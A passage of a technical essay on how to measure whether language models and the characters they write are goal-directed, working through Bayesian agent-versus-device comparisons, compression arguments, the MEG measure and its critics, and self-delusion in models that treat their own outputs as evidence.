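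| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the odds favour the agent description by about 940 to 1 (6.85 nats). They also favour it when the triangle takes the roundabout route, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there at all.

The other two device verdicts are for a triangle that follows walls and for random motion. Orseau and colleagues say that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the triangle's motion better than a desire to avoid walls. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so their figures show only that the rule explains the motion better than wanting a balloon does. For random motion, the posterior is 92 per cent for a device, but a uniform guess among four moves would have had a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6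 nats, lower than either mixture's. "Device" can therefore mean only that the listed goals fit badly, and the device rules may fit badly too.

### One agent with changing goals, or several agents?

In another trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. The log loss is 64.5 nats for the device mixture and 92.1 for an agent with a single fixed goal, so the triangle looks like a device. For an agent that may change goals, the loss is only 30.3, and by that comparison the triangle is clearly an agent.

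Orseau and colleagues allow for changes of mind with a switching prior, under which the agent changes goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the agent never changes goals, this prior lowers the log-probability of its behaviour by at most ln(t + 1) nats, about 3.9 after 50 steps. A switch adds a penalty of roughly ln(t + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of goals. With four goals, the penalty for a switch at step 20 is 4.4 nats, which is small if the switch explains the rest of the route.

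Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, so we have to infer from the formulas how it would classify language models.

A transcript with several characters has much the same form as the switching trajectory. Suppose that Greta makes the first fifty door choices in a text adventure and Otto makes the next fifty. The switching mixture fits this well, with gold as the goal for the first fifty choices and safety from the curse for the rest. A reader could conclude either that a single agent lost its taste for gold halfway through or that a second agent replaced the first. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) would suit the second interpretation, since it treats each author of a text as having beliefs and desires drawn from a population. Both interpretations assign the same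 probability to every choice, so a longer transcript wouldn't help the reader decide between them. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system from the start, and their method doesn't determine how many systems there are.

If Greta and Otto take turns at every door, the switching prior stops working. Guessing by coin toss gives a loss of 0.69 nats per choice. Knowing whose turn it is lowers the loss to 0.33, a reduction of 0.37 nats, but with two goals a switch at the tenth choice adds about 3.1. Adding a rule that the goal depends on the name in the text takes fewer nats. That rule again describes either two agents or one agent who wants gold under the name Greta and safety under the name Otto.

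One could look for information that leaks between the two characters. If Otto acted on a secret that only Greta had heard, that would be evidence of some kind of shared mind. But it might show only that one network wrote both parts, which is already known.

### Can a goal beat the network's own probabilities?

When the system is the network, the observer can know the right device exactly, because anyone with the weights can calculate the probability of every possible next token. The average loss from predicting these tokens, like the pretraining loss, is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that this loss, measured in bits, is also the average length per token to which an observer could compress the text using those predictions. For Greta's doors, predicting with the network's own probabilities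 gives an average loss of 0.325 nats per choice. The hypothesis that she wants gold and errs one time in ten gives the same loss, while the hypothesis that she wants gold and errs one time in five gives 0.362.

A goal can fit a lucky sample better than the network's probabilities do, for instance if Greta happens to find the gold ten times in a row and the hypothesis is that she never errs. On average, though, a goal can at best fit equally well, so it has to be simpler to be the better explanation.

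The two-part code, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines it, puts simplicity and accuracy on one scale:

total bits = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data with the model's help

Suppose a network has 100 billion parameters and each takes 8 bits to write down, so describing the network takes 8 × 10¹¹ bits. Suppose also that a goal takes only 1,000 bits to state but predicts each token one bit worse than the network does. Over a single conversation of 10,000 tokens, the network's better predictions save 10,000 bits, so the goal is by far the better explanation. The two are roughly level after 80 million such conversations, or about 8 × 10¹¹ tokens, and beyond that the network is the better explanation.

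So the same network can count as an agent in each conversation and as a device over all of them together. Using a separate goal for each conversation would barely change this result, since 80 million goals would take 8 × 10¹⁰ bits, a tenth of the number needed to describe the network. A single goal covering every tax form, love letter and pirate story would presumably predict far more than one bit per token worse than the network, so the device would become the better explanation after much less text.

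Delétang and colleagues measured the same trade-off in practice. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size, while the compression program gzip reached 32.3 per cent. Llama 2's figure rose to 1,408.9 per cent when they added its parameters, at 16 bits each, to the compressed size. A network with 3.2 million parameters compressed the text to 17.0 per cent, or 17.7 per cent with its parameters included.

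### How many bits is a network?

The figure of 8 bits per parameter is a storage convention. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much information the weights can hold. They trained networks of different sizes on random data, which a network can only memorise, and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their largest network had 1.5 billion parameters, but if the result held at 100 billion, the break-even point would fall to 3.6 × 10¹¹ tokens.

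Another approach, prequential coding, avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender encodes each new piece of data with the network as trained so far, and both then train on that piece. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that this reduced the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to about 2 per cent of their original size. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same code to estimate the number of bits needed to describe the final network alone, by adding up how far the loss was above its final level at each stage of training. If a network's loss averaged 0.05 bits above its final level over 10 trillion training tokens, describing the network would take 5 × 10¹¹ bits, not far from the storage figure.

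For an observer who already has the training data, however, the network has a short description, because the training script is enough to recreate the weights. If the script takes a million bits, the network becomes a better explanation than the goal after a million tokens, or about a hundred conversations. Orseau and colleagues would accept this, since they call their probability subjective and suggest that the prior could reflect what the observer already knows. But it means the verdict on a network can change with the observer's knowledge, even if the network and what it writes stay the same.

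### A goal needs something to put it into words

All these break-even figures depend on a 1,000-bit goal predicting text nearly as well as the network does, but a goal can't predict text on its own. "Greta wants gold" makes one door more likely than the other, but it doesn't help predict whether the next sentence begins with "She" or "The". The observer also needs a language model to turn the goal into words, and the description has to include that model.

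If the observer uses the network itself for this, the hypothesis becomes "this network plus this goal". It takes 8 × 10¹¹ bits to specify the network and another 1,000 to specify the goal, and the combination can't predict the network's output better than the network's own probabilities do. On average, it therefore does worse than the network alone, however long the transcript. A smaller language model plus a goal would be a genuine alternative because it wouldn't contain the network, but the result would then depend mostly on how the two language models compare in size and accuracy.

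Orseau and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by including a planner in the program, which adds a fixed length. If the prior also penalises computing time but doesn't count the time agents spend planning, it penalises devices so heavily that everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by squaring each goal's weight, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. In gridworlds the planner is small, but with text, turning a goal into behaviour takes a language model, which is vastly longer than any goal.

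The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, plays well even without looking ahead, by reacting to the position on the board. Orseau and colleagues say that it nevertheless strongly invites a description in terms of goals, because its weights are a long and apparently arbitrary list, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. This argument applies less well to a language model and the goal of predicting text. The rules of go fit on a page, and with enough computing time an observer could work out good moves from the rules and the goal. To work out good predictions from the goal of predicting well, the observer would also have to know how people write, which is most of what the model's weights contain.

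### Coding only the choices

The observer can treat the text as input and score only the character's choices, so that neither description has to predict any words. The network's exact probabilities can still serve as a device description, but they save at most one bit per choice between two doors. In a transcript of realistic length, those savings will never offset the description's 8 × 10¹¹ bits.

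Suppose that Greta plays 100 times, with the mark on each side in half the plays, and opens the marked door 45 times out of 50 on both sides. For a choice between two actions, the formula of Orseau and colleagues reduces to

π_u(y | x) = 1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, T⁺))

where T is the number of plays, T⁺ is the number in which she took the best action, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to pick T⁺ plays out of T. With T = 100 and T⁺ = 90, wanting gold costs 35.1 nats. A device mixture like the one in the gridworld, which learns separate frequencies for each position of the mark, costs 37.0. The odds are about 7 to 1 for an agent, and they rise to only about 21 to 1 after 1,000 plays at the same rate.

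That small lead depends on the choice of devices. The goal leads because it has one error rate to estimate, while the device mixture has two. The device "open the marked door, with some fixed rate of error" also has only one, and it scores exactly 35.1 nats. With that device included, Greta is as borderline as the thermostat.

Kenton and colleagues raise this as one of two objections to the comparison. They argue that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, its behaviour already has a very short description, which a goal can't shorten. There are four deterministic rules for Greta's doors (left, right, marked, unmarked), so specifying one takes two bits. A related measure by Kosoy, which Xu and Rivera restate, gives a similar result. It compares the complexity of the goal with that of the simplest policy that achieves the goal at least as well. For Greta that policy is "open the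 marked door", so she scores close to zero even though billions of weights produce her choices.

The goal has a larger advantage over the table in a richer story. Suppose Greta is in a house of twenty rooms with four exits each, and the observer has a map. A table that lists her exit from every room takes 40 bits. "She is heading for the gold in room 13" takes fewer than 5 bits, because it only has to identify the room and the observer can read the route from the map. If her choices fit that goal in every room, the goal description is about 35 bits shorter than the table. This advantage belongs to the character, since the same network would generate moves away from room 13 if the opening text were about Otto.

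### Which goal, and at what price?

With two doors, the observer gets the same figure from the formula whether Greta took the best action 90 times or 10 times, because C(100, 90) equals C(100, 10). The hypothesis that she wants gold and errs a tenth of the time therefore ties with the hypothesis that she wants to avoid gold and errs nine tenths of the time. The comparison may classify her as an agent without showing whether she has Greta's goal or Otto's.

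Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. They argue that for any sensible split, there is another of similar complexity in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. There are also simpler, degenerate splits, such as a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. An observer therefore has to assume something about how rational the person is, which can't be inferred from the behaviour alone. For Greta, it would be enough to assume that ε is below one half. In the gridworld, a triangle that errs has several wrong moves to choose from, so a reversed goal generally predicts its path less well.

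*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) presents a further challenge for the Bayesian approach. It shows that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to achieve some goal, even if that goal is only to behave in exactly that way, and that no random behaviour is uniquely best for any goal. A program that samples tokens makes Greta's choices random, so the comparison can treat her only as an agent that makes mistakes. If the program always took the most probable token instead, some goal would fit everything the network ever wrote. But the trivial goal of writing exactly that text takes about as many bits to state as the network itself, so the prior on goals has to rule it out.

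The second objection from Kenton and colleagues is that the comparison uses only what a system actually does, so something that is optimal by accident, like their rock that happens to fit a pipe, may count as an agent. Pure accident is unlikely in a long transcript. If each of the twenty rooms has one best exit, a randomly chosen table of exits would be right in all of them about once in 10¹² tries. The stubborn man who wants gold but trusts only the mark is a harder case, because as long as the gold stays behind the marked door, his record looks the same as Greta's and he gets the same odds.

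Their records differ if the program moves the gold to the unmarked door after fifty plays and the change is stated in the text. Greta follows the gold, and explaining her 100 plays by a desire for gold still takes 35.1 nats. The stubborn man keeps opening the marked door nine times out of ten, so he takes the best action in only half of all plays. Explaining his plays by a desire for gold takes 71.4 nats, while explaining them by the rule "open the marked door" takes 35.1. The observer can now tell Greta and the stubborn man apart, but only because someone has changed the effects of their actions, which is the experiment that the adaptation test requires.

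## How strongly do the choices point to a goal, and whose goal is it?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores each proposed goal, such as "gold is good", by how much better than chance it predicts the choices, measured in nats. The score can distinguish a weak preference from a strong one, and the same policy can have different scores for gold and for safety. MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure only in a small gridworld, so the scores for Greta and Otto below come from putting invented numbers into their formula.

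### From a goal to a prediction

An observer who knows that a mouse wants cheese still can't predict how often it will get any, because the mouse may be skilled or clumsy. For each level of average utility that some policy could attain, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that attains that level. This way they assume only the mouse's goal and its rate of success.

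For a single decision, these model policies all have the same form:

m(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of choosing d in situation s, and β represents skill. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. A negative β describes something that steers away from the goal.

MEG is the score of the model policy that predicts the real policy π best:

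MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π[ Σ_D ( ln m(D | Pa_D) − ln(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts a decision D from Pa_D, the information available at the time. The second measures how well a uniform guess among the |dom(D)| options would do. The formula averages the difference between the two over what π does, then sums over all decisions.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese has utility 1 and no cheese has utility −1. The best model has β = ln 2, because e^β is then 2, e^−β is ½, and 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average log-probability is

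0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, because a model with unlimited β predicts it perfectly.

When there are several decisions in a row, an option's value in the model depends partly on what will follow, assuming later choices are equally imperfect. An algorithm finds β by trial, raising it when the real policy earns more than the model and lowering it when the policy earns less.

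MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure, one of which is that the score stays the same when a utility function is multiplied by any number except zero or has a constant added to it. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If β were fixed at 1, the prediction for the mouse that always finds cheese would have an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities would raise it to −0.018, making the mouse look more goal-directed even though its behaviour had not changed.

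The score ranges from zero, which a uniformly random policy gets, to the sum of ln |dom(D)| over the decisions. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the unique best or unique worst policy for the goal. If many policies do equally well, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal.

Finally, the score is zero for any utility function that the decisions cannot affect.

An observer who doesn't know the goal can search a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. In one version of the measure, the observer specifies only a set of target variables, such as whether the treasure is found, and searches every utility function over them. If the treasure is either found or not, there are three to try, which give higher utility to finding it, higher utility to not finding it, or equal utility to both.

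### Policies beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right. It gets 10 points on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere, and a wind pushes it one extra square upwards 30 per cent of the time. They scored each policy both for this reward and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

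| Share of random moves | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall as the moves become more random, as expected, but the gap between the columns is more surprising. A policy that takes the best move nine times out of ten scores very low for pursuing the reward it was built for. This is probably because the model assigns a lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, while these policies make mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Fictional characters often make serious mistakes, so a reckless treasure hunter could score low for pursuing a treasure she badly wants.

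A second experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for the true reward was 37.8 with one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 as squares were added. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a decrease, although the score rose at the last step. The score for the best utility found stayed between 32 and 36. They explain that the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the policy of an agent that wants only those.

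### Greta and Otto in one pool

Greta would score 0.37 for gold at the 90 per cent used so far. To match the mouse, suppose instead that she opens the marked door 80 per cent of the time and Otto avoids it 80 per cent of the time. Both then score 0.19 for gold, because a model with β = −ln 2 predicts Otto exactly as well as Greta's model predicts her.

MacDermott and colleagues accept this result. They say the measure captures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and Otto's record of missing gold is no more accidental than Greta's record of finding it. Anyone who wants a signed score can multiply it by −1 when the policy does worse than chance, which gives Otto −0.19. A later measure, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), already includes a sign.

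Pooling the two characters in equal parts cancels out their preferences again, so no value of β predicts the choices better than a coin toss, and the pooled policy scores 0 for gold. With three parts Greta to one part Otto, the policy chooses the marked door 65 per cent of the time and scores 0.05.

The score of zero depends on how success is defined. Suppose the utility is 1 whenever the character gets what they want, which is gold for Greta and no gold for Otto. The graph then needs a variable for the character's name, with one arrow to the choice and another to the utility. The same plays now meet the goal 80 per cent of the time, and the pool scores 0.19 again. MacDermott and colleagues recommend this treatment for agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness can be fully measured only if the instruction is among the target variables. A language model's opening text works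 much like an instruction.

So the network does not favor gold overall, but its choices reliably serve whichever character it is writing. One could describe this as two characters with opposite goals, or as one network whose goal is to give each character what they want. Both descriptions predict the same choices and get the same score.

The two descriptions can score slightly differently if the characters differ in skill. Suppose Greta succeeds 90 per cent of the time and Otto 70 per cent. Scored separately, they get 0.37 and 0.08, an average of 0.23. Scored together for "this character's goal is met", they get 0.19, because a single β has to cover both. The gap isn't evidence for two agents, because it disappears if the observer searches every utility function over the name and the treasure. The search finds one in which Greta cares more about the outcome than Otto does, and the joint score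 returns to 0.23. When the name is among the targets, the best score for the pool is always the average of the characters' own scores, whether or not the characters have anything in common, so it can't be evidence of a goal at the level of the network.

A utility function that ignores the character's name and still scores above zero would be better evidence. Suppose that Greta, Otto and every other character avoid a dangerous-looking door 70 per cent of the time when a safe one is beside it. Their pooled choices then score 0.08 for safety, whatever mix of characters the investigator uses. The caution that Zhang and colleagues found across personas could in principle produce such a score, whether that caution is a goal or only a habit.

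### Doors or tokens

Greta chooses between two doors, so the upper limit for one decision is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The network chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, which raises the limit to ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, if there are 100,000 of them. The table gives the scores for gold under both descriptions, assuming that a token naming neither door opens nothing and yields no gold.

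| Policy | Finds gold | Score, two doors | Score, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the marked door | 100% | 0.69 | 11.51 |
| Greta | 80% | 0.19 | 8.71 |
| Greta and Otto in equal parts | 50% | 0 | 5.06 |
| Otto | 20% | 0.19 | 1.80 |

Both columns use the same text and probabilities, but they define chance differently. A random token opens the marked door once in 100,000 tries, so even Otto, who finds gold in a fifth of his plays, does far better than chance. His score for gold would now be positive under the signed version too. The pool, which had no lean towards gold, scores five nats.

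Those five nats come from the network knowing enough about English and the game to write "left" or "right" at that point in the sentence rather than an unrelated word. This knowledge raises Greta's and Otto's scores equally. Dividing each score by its upper limit doesn't remove the effect, since Greta gets 28 per cent of the maximum when the options are doors and 76 per cent when they are tokens. To measure what a character wants, an investigator should offer the model only options that the character could recognise as choices.

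The choice of target matters as much. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough, so there is little point in scoring a language model for the text it outputs. Sampling the text doesn't avoid this problem. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a language model is always optimal, in the same "soft" sense as the model policies above, for some reward over tokens. This is because the network computes a number for each token and turns these numbers into probabilities with the same exponential formula, so some reward always gives exactly those probabilities. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) adds that the result also holds when a block of several tokens is treated as a single action.

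Greta, Otto and the drunkard who opens doors at random would all fit perfectly, and their scores would differ only according to how predictable their text is.

Another of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems supports the same conclusion. If decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the outcome. An agent that steers towards something next week must also appear to steer towards something tomorrow. A language model affects the world only through its text, so its score for the text is always at least as high as its score for anything beyond the text. To learn about Greta's interest in gold, the observer has to score only the treasure, not her words.

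### A score for predicting well

The most obvious candidate goal for the network itself is accurate prediction. In pretraining, the network's decision is its prediction, and utility is high when the loss is low. The usual loss has a single best prediction for each context, and a well-trained network comes close to it, so the network's score would be near the upper limit.

That limit is fairly arbitrary. If the investigator rounds the probability of the marked door to whole percentages, there are 101 possible predictions and the limit is 4.6 nats. With tenths of a per cent, there are 1,001 and the limit is 6.9. The investigator can also treat the token that a program draws from the network's probabilities as the decision, with a utility of 1 if it matches what the writer wrote. The best policy would then always draw the most probable token. A network that sends Greta to the marked door in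 nine cases out of ten, exactly as often as writers do, would look like a slightly imperfect predictor and score 0.37.

A high score would show that the network's predictions are much too good to be luck, but a printed tide table would also score high for predicting high water. A high score wouldn't show that the network has the goal of making text easier to predict. The network can't influence the text it sees in pretraining, so its score for any utility function over that text alone is zero.

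In a conversation, the proposed goal of accurate next-token prediction doesn't apply, because no record exists of what the next token should have been. If whatever token the network produces counts as correct, every policy is equally accurate and the score is zero. One can still score the network in use for other goals, such as getting gold or the user's approval, but those scores change with the opening text.

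### Missing cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise several technical objections to MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective quantity. Their first example is a mouse in a grid without cheese. Wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other strategy, and they argue that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence.

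The formula doesn't have this consequence, because a mouse that can't affect its supply of cheese gets a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. But the score measures evidence above chance, in nats, and doesn't rank a behaviour against the best one available. If every behaviour scores zero, the grid provides no evidence of goal-directedness, rather than strong evidence for all of them. The objection still holds in one respect, since a score of zero doesn't distinguish a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that has never had the opportunity to look for it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

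In a cleverer example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The mouse's moves do have effects here, so Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the theorem about causal influence applies. The score is zero whether or not it does. If left and right lead to the same utility, the exponential formula gives them equal probability at every β, so the model predicts no better than a coin toss. Greta likewise scores zero for gold if there is gold behind both doors. If she still opens the marked door 80 per cent of the time, she scores 0.19 for opening marked doors. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a modeller could choose variables that make the black hole look like a goal, for instance by giving more utility for reaching it from the left, but the choice of variables affects the score in other cases too.

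Their worry about how finely to specify goals is harder to answer. They ask how one could distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or to keep for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin.

MEG can distinguish two goals if they recommend different choices in some plays, but goals that recommend the same choice in every play get the same score. Suppose the marked door hides gold in half the plays and silver in the other half, with nothing behind the other door. If Greta opens the marked door 80 per cent of the time for gold and 50 per cent for silver, "she wants gold" scores 0.10 and "she wants precious metal" scores 0.05. If she opens it 80 per cent of the time for both, the scores are 0.10 and 0.19. In CliffWorld, a real case of this kind, the search favoured the nearest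 goal squares over the full goal region.

This answers the objection only for goals that someone has thought to test. The possible conditions are endless, and testing each one requires plays in which it makes a difference. This may not be a defect in the measure when it is applied to a character in a story. If the text never settles whether Greta would accept silver, there may be no answer until someone asks.

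The last example has two mice that decide simultaneously. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each decision depends on the other, so the graph contains a loop and the product of probabilities that MEG relies on no longer exists. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They also note that a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse has to work out which.

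Some of the difficulty comes from the set-up, since a mouse can hardly observe a decision that the other mouse is making at the same moment. If each sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears. Text already has this order, since Otto's line can depend on Greta's earlier line but not on her next one. An observer can then hold Otto's policy fixed, treat him as part of Greta's surroundings, and score Greta alone.

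Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the maximum-entropy approach to infer the goals of several agents at once. Their method assumes that the agents take turns adjusting their actions while the others' stay fixed, each with the kind of imperfect skill that β describes. In simulated tasks that mixed cooperation and competition, it recovered rewards that correlated highly with the true ones. This shows that goals can sometimes be measured when a second agent is present, although the tasks were much simpler than a conversation and the method doesn't make bluffing easy to detect.

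### What changes from the adaptation test

Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test inspired MEG, and MacDermott and colleagues explain in an appendix how the two differ. Their main objection is that the adaptation test depends on how the modeller labels variables. The mouse with its cheese counts as an agent only if the modeller marks some variables as mechanisms, even though the causal structure is the same either way. MEG uses an ordinary causal graph and gives the same score in both cases.

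This removes the difficulty over how to draw the announcement that the gold has moved, because MEG treats it as one more thing Greta knows when she chooses. Suppose the program swaps the doors in half the plays and always announces the swap in the text. The original Greta finds the gold 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the doors are swapped, and scores 0.37. The stubborn man who trusts only the mark scores zero because he finds it half the time, which is no better than chance.

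A score of zero seems harsh for the stubborn man, who wants gold and is only wrong about where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes judging an agent's behaviour by its internal beliefs as well as by the facts. The stubborn man would score as well as Greta if he were judged by his beliefs.

The appendix lists further differences between the two tests. The adaptation test looks for utilities among the variables already in the graph, while MEG adds a utility as a hypothesis about the system's goal. MEG also gives a degree rather than a yes or no, and it can be computed on a laptop, at least for small grids, while the adaptation test exists only as a theoretical procedure. MEG still needs more than a record of behaviour, because the observer has to be able to run other policies in the same environment to see what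 they would achieve.

Fixed policies also do better on MEG than on the adaptation test. A thermostat on its own fails the adaptation test, but it would score well on MEG for keeping a room warm. A language model with fixed weights can score well in the same way, and so can any rule that happens to suit its surroundings.

MacDermott and colleagues say the measure's main drawback is that it describes behaviour only in the situations observed, and a utility function that fits there may fail elsewhere. If nobody ever moves the gold, the stubborn man scores 0.37 for it, the same as Greta. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides what it does. A similar problem arises with language models. *When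 Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes and predicted further choices of the same kind with 94 per cent accuracy, but it reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

Two policies that agree almost everywhere can also get very different scores if their first moves differ, because they may then spend their time in different places. In generated text, the first move might be a single word. If Greta's opening line sends her to the harbour instead of the house with the doors, she may never face a choice that involves gold, and the same character policy will then score nothing for gold. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG on plays in which someone has intervened, as the adaptation test requires, but they leave this to future work.

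## What is a character's environment when the network writes that too?

In Greta's game, a program determines what lies behind each door. Without the program, the network would write that Greta opens the left door and then write what she finds there. All three tests assume that an action has effects in some environment, but in such a story the same network produces both the action and its effects.

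Two other arrangements are common. In a conversation, a person replies to the character. In tool use, the network writes a command, and software runs it and adds the result to the context, as Greta's program does. The network's own words, the person's replies and the software's output all enter the context as tokens, which the network processes in the same way. This can lead to errors, because the network's own words are not evidence about the world in the way that words from outside are.

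### A treasure hunter with a map

Suppose the pretraining text includes many stories about hunters who have studied a map and always open the door with the gold. The stories never describe what the map shows, there is no chalk mark, and the gold is behind the left door as often as the right. The network can't predict which door the next hunter will open, so it assigns "left" and "right" a probability of 50 per cent each. A random draw then picks "left". How likely is it that the gold is behind the left door?

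One approach is to condition on the choice, which means treating it as evidence. A hunter with a map goes left with probability 1 if the gold is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, so Bayes' rule gives

P(gold left | "left") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

This is correct for someone reading the original stories, because the hunter's choice reveals what was on the map. But the random draw didn't consult a map. The other approach treats the choice as an intervention, which removes the factor for how hunters choose:

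P(gold left | do("left")) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through the same problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. They call the first answer a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. If the hunters were right only nine times out of ten, conditioning would give 0.9 and intervening would still give 0.5.

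The network in this example predicts the stories as well as anything could, so more data or a larger network wouldn't remove the problem, but including the gold's location in its input would. If a chalk mark on the left door shows that the gold is there, both calculations give the same answer. Greta's original game avoids self-delusion for this reason, and Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible wherever observations are informative enough.

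### The Bayesian control rule

The idea goes back to *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009), which describes a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses the model to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to her evidence, since it only reflects what she already believes. But if she gives it to the source of the original data and the source responds with new data, she can learn from the response.

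Their Bayesian control rule applies this to an agent that doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in but has a suitable policy for each. At every step, the agent draws a world at random according to its current beliefs, acts as would suit that world, and observes the result. It then updates the probability of each world m using only the observations o, given the actions a:

P(m | do(a₁), o₁, …, do(aₜ), oₜ) ∝ P(m) · Π P(oₖ | m, earlier steps, aₖ)

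An ordinary Bayesian update would also multiply by the probability of each action in world m.

Ortega and Braun compared the two updates in a simulation with two possible worlds. In one, the suitable policy outputs a 1 nine times out of ten and the environment returns a 1 six times out of ten. In the other, both favor 0 by the same margins. Under the ordinary update, each action shifts the odds between the worlds by a factor of 9, while each observation shifts them by only 1.5, so a few early actions can outweigh a lot of real evidence. The agent using the ordinary update sometimes settled on the wrong world, while the agent using the control rule always found the right one.

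Ortega and colleagues give a similar example with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which is best picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model that imitates this expert picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3, rather than any given rival, is the best to a third of what they were. If the model also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it multiplies those odds by six, so they end up double what they were before the choice and the loss.

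They show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine, and one of these chose machine 3 in 19 rounds although that machine paid out only five times. With intervention, all three runs ended up mostly on the best machine.

This matters for the experiment in which Greta plays repeated rounds and the investigator checks whether she changes doors after the gold moves. A network that treats her past choices as evidence of where the gold is might keep sending her to an empty door. She would then fail the adaptation test even if everything else in the text showed that she wanted gold.

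### When the story fits the choice

When the network writes a story alone, it is hard to call its certainty a mistake. Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect of an intervention depends on causal order. If the choice comes before the gold's position and determines it, then choosing "left" does put the gold on the left. In the story, the gold has no position until the network writes one, and once the text says "left", the most likely continuation is that the hunter finds gold there.

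The hunter therefore succeeds in every story. If a program had placed the gold beforehand, the same network would succeed only half the time. Yet when the network writes the whole story, the hunter's choice doesn't affect the outcome. If someone changes "left" to "right" before the network continues, the hunter still finds gold, on the right.

In *Simulators*, janus points out that the downfall of an ambitious villain who overlooks something is a predictable pattern. A villain in such a story could make excellent choices and still fail. Whether a character succeeds or fails depends on what usually happens in that kind of story, so the outcome is weak evidence about the character's agency.

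The MEG score depends on when the gold's position is fixed. An observer who assumes that it was fixed before the choice, and that the hunter knew it, sees a perfect record and assigns the maximum score of 0.69 nats per choice. An observer who knows that the network wrote the position afterwards assigns zero, because either door leads to gold and a choice that can't affect the outcome scores zero.

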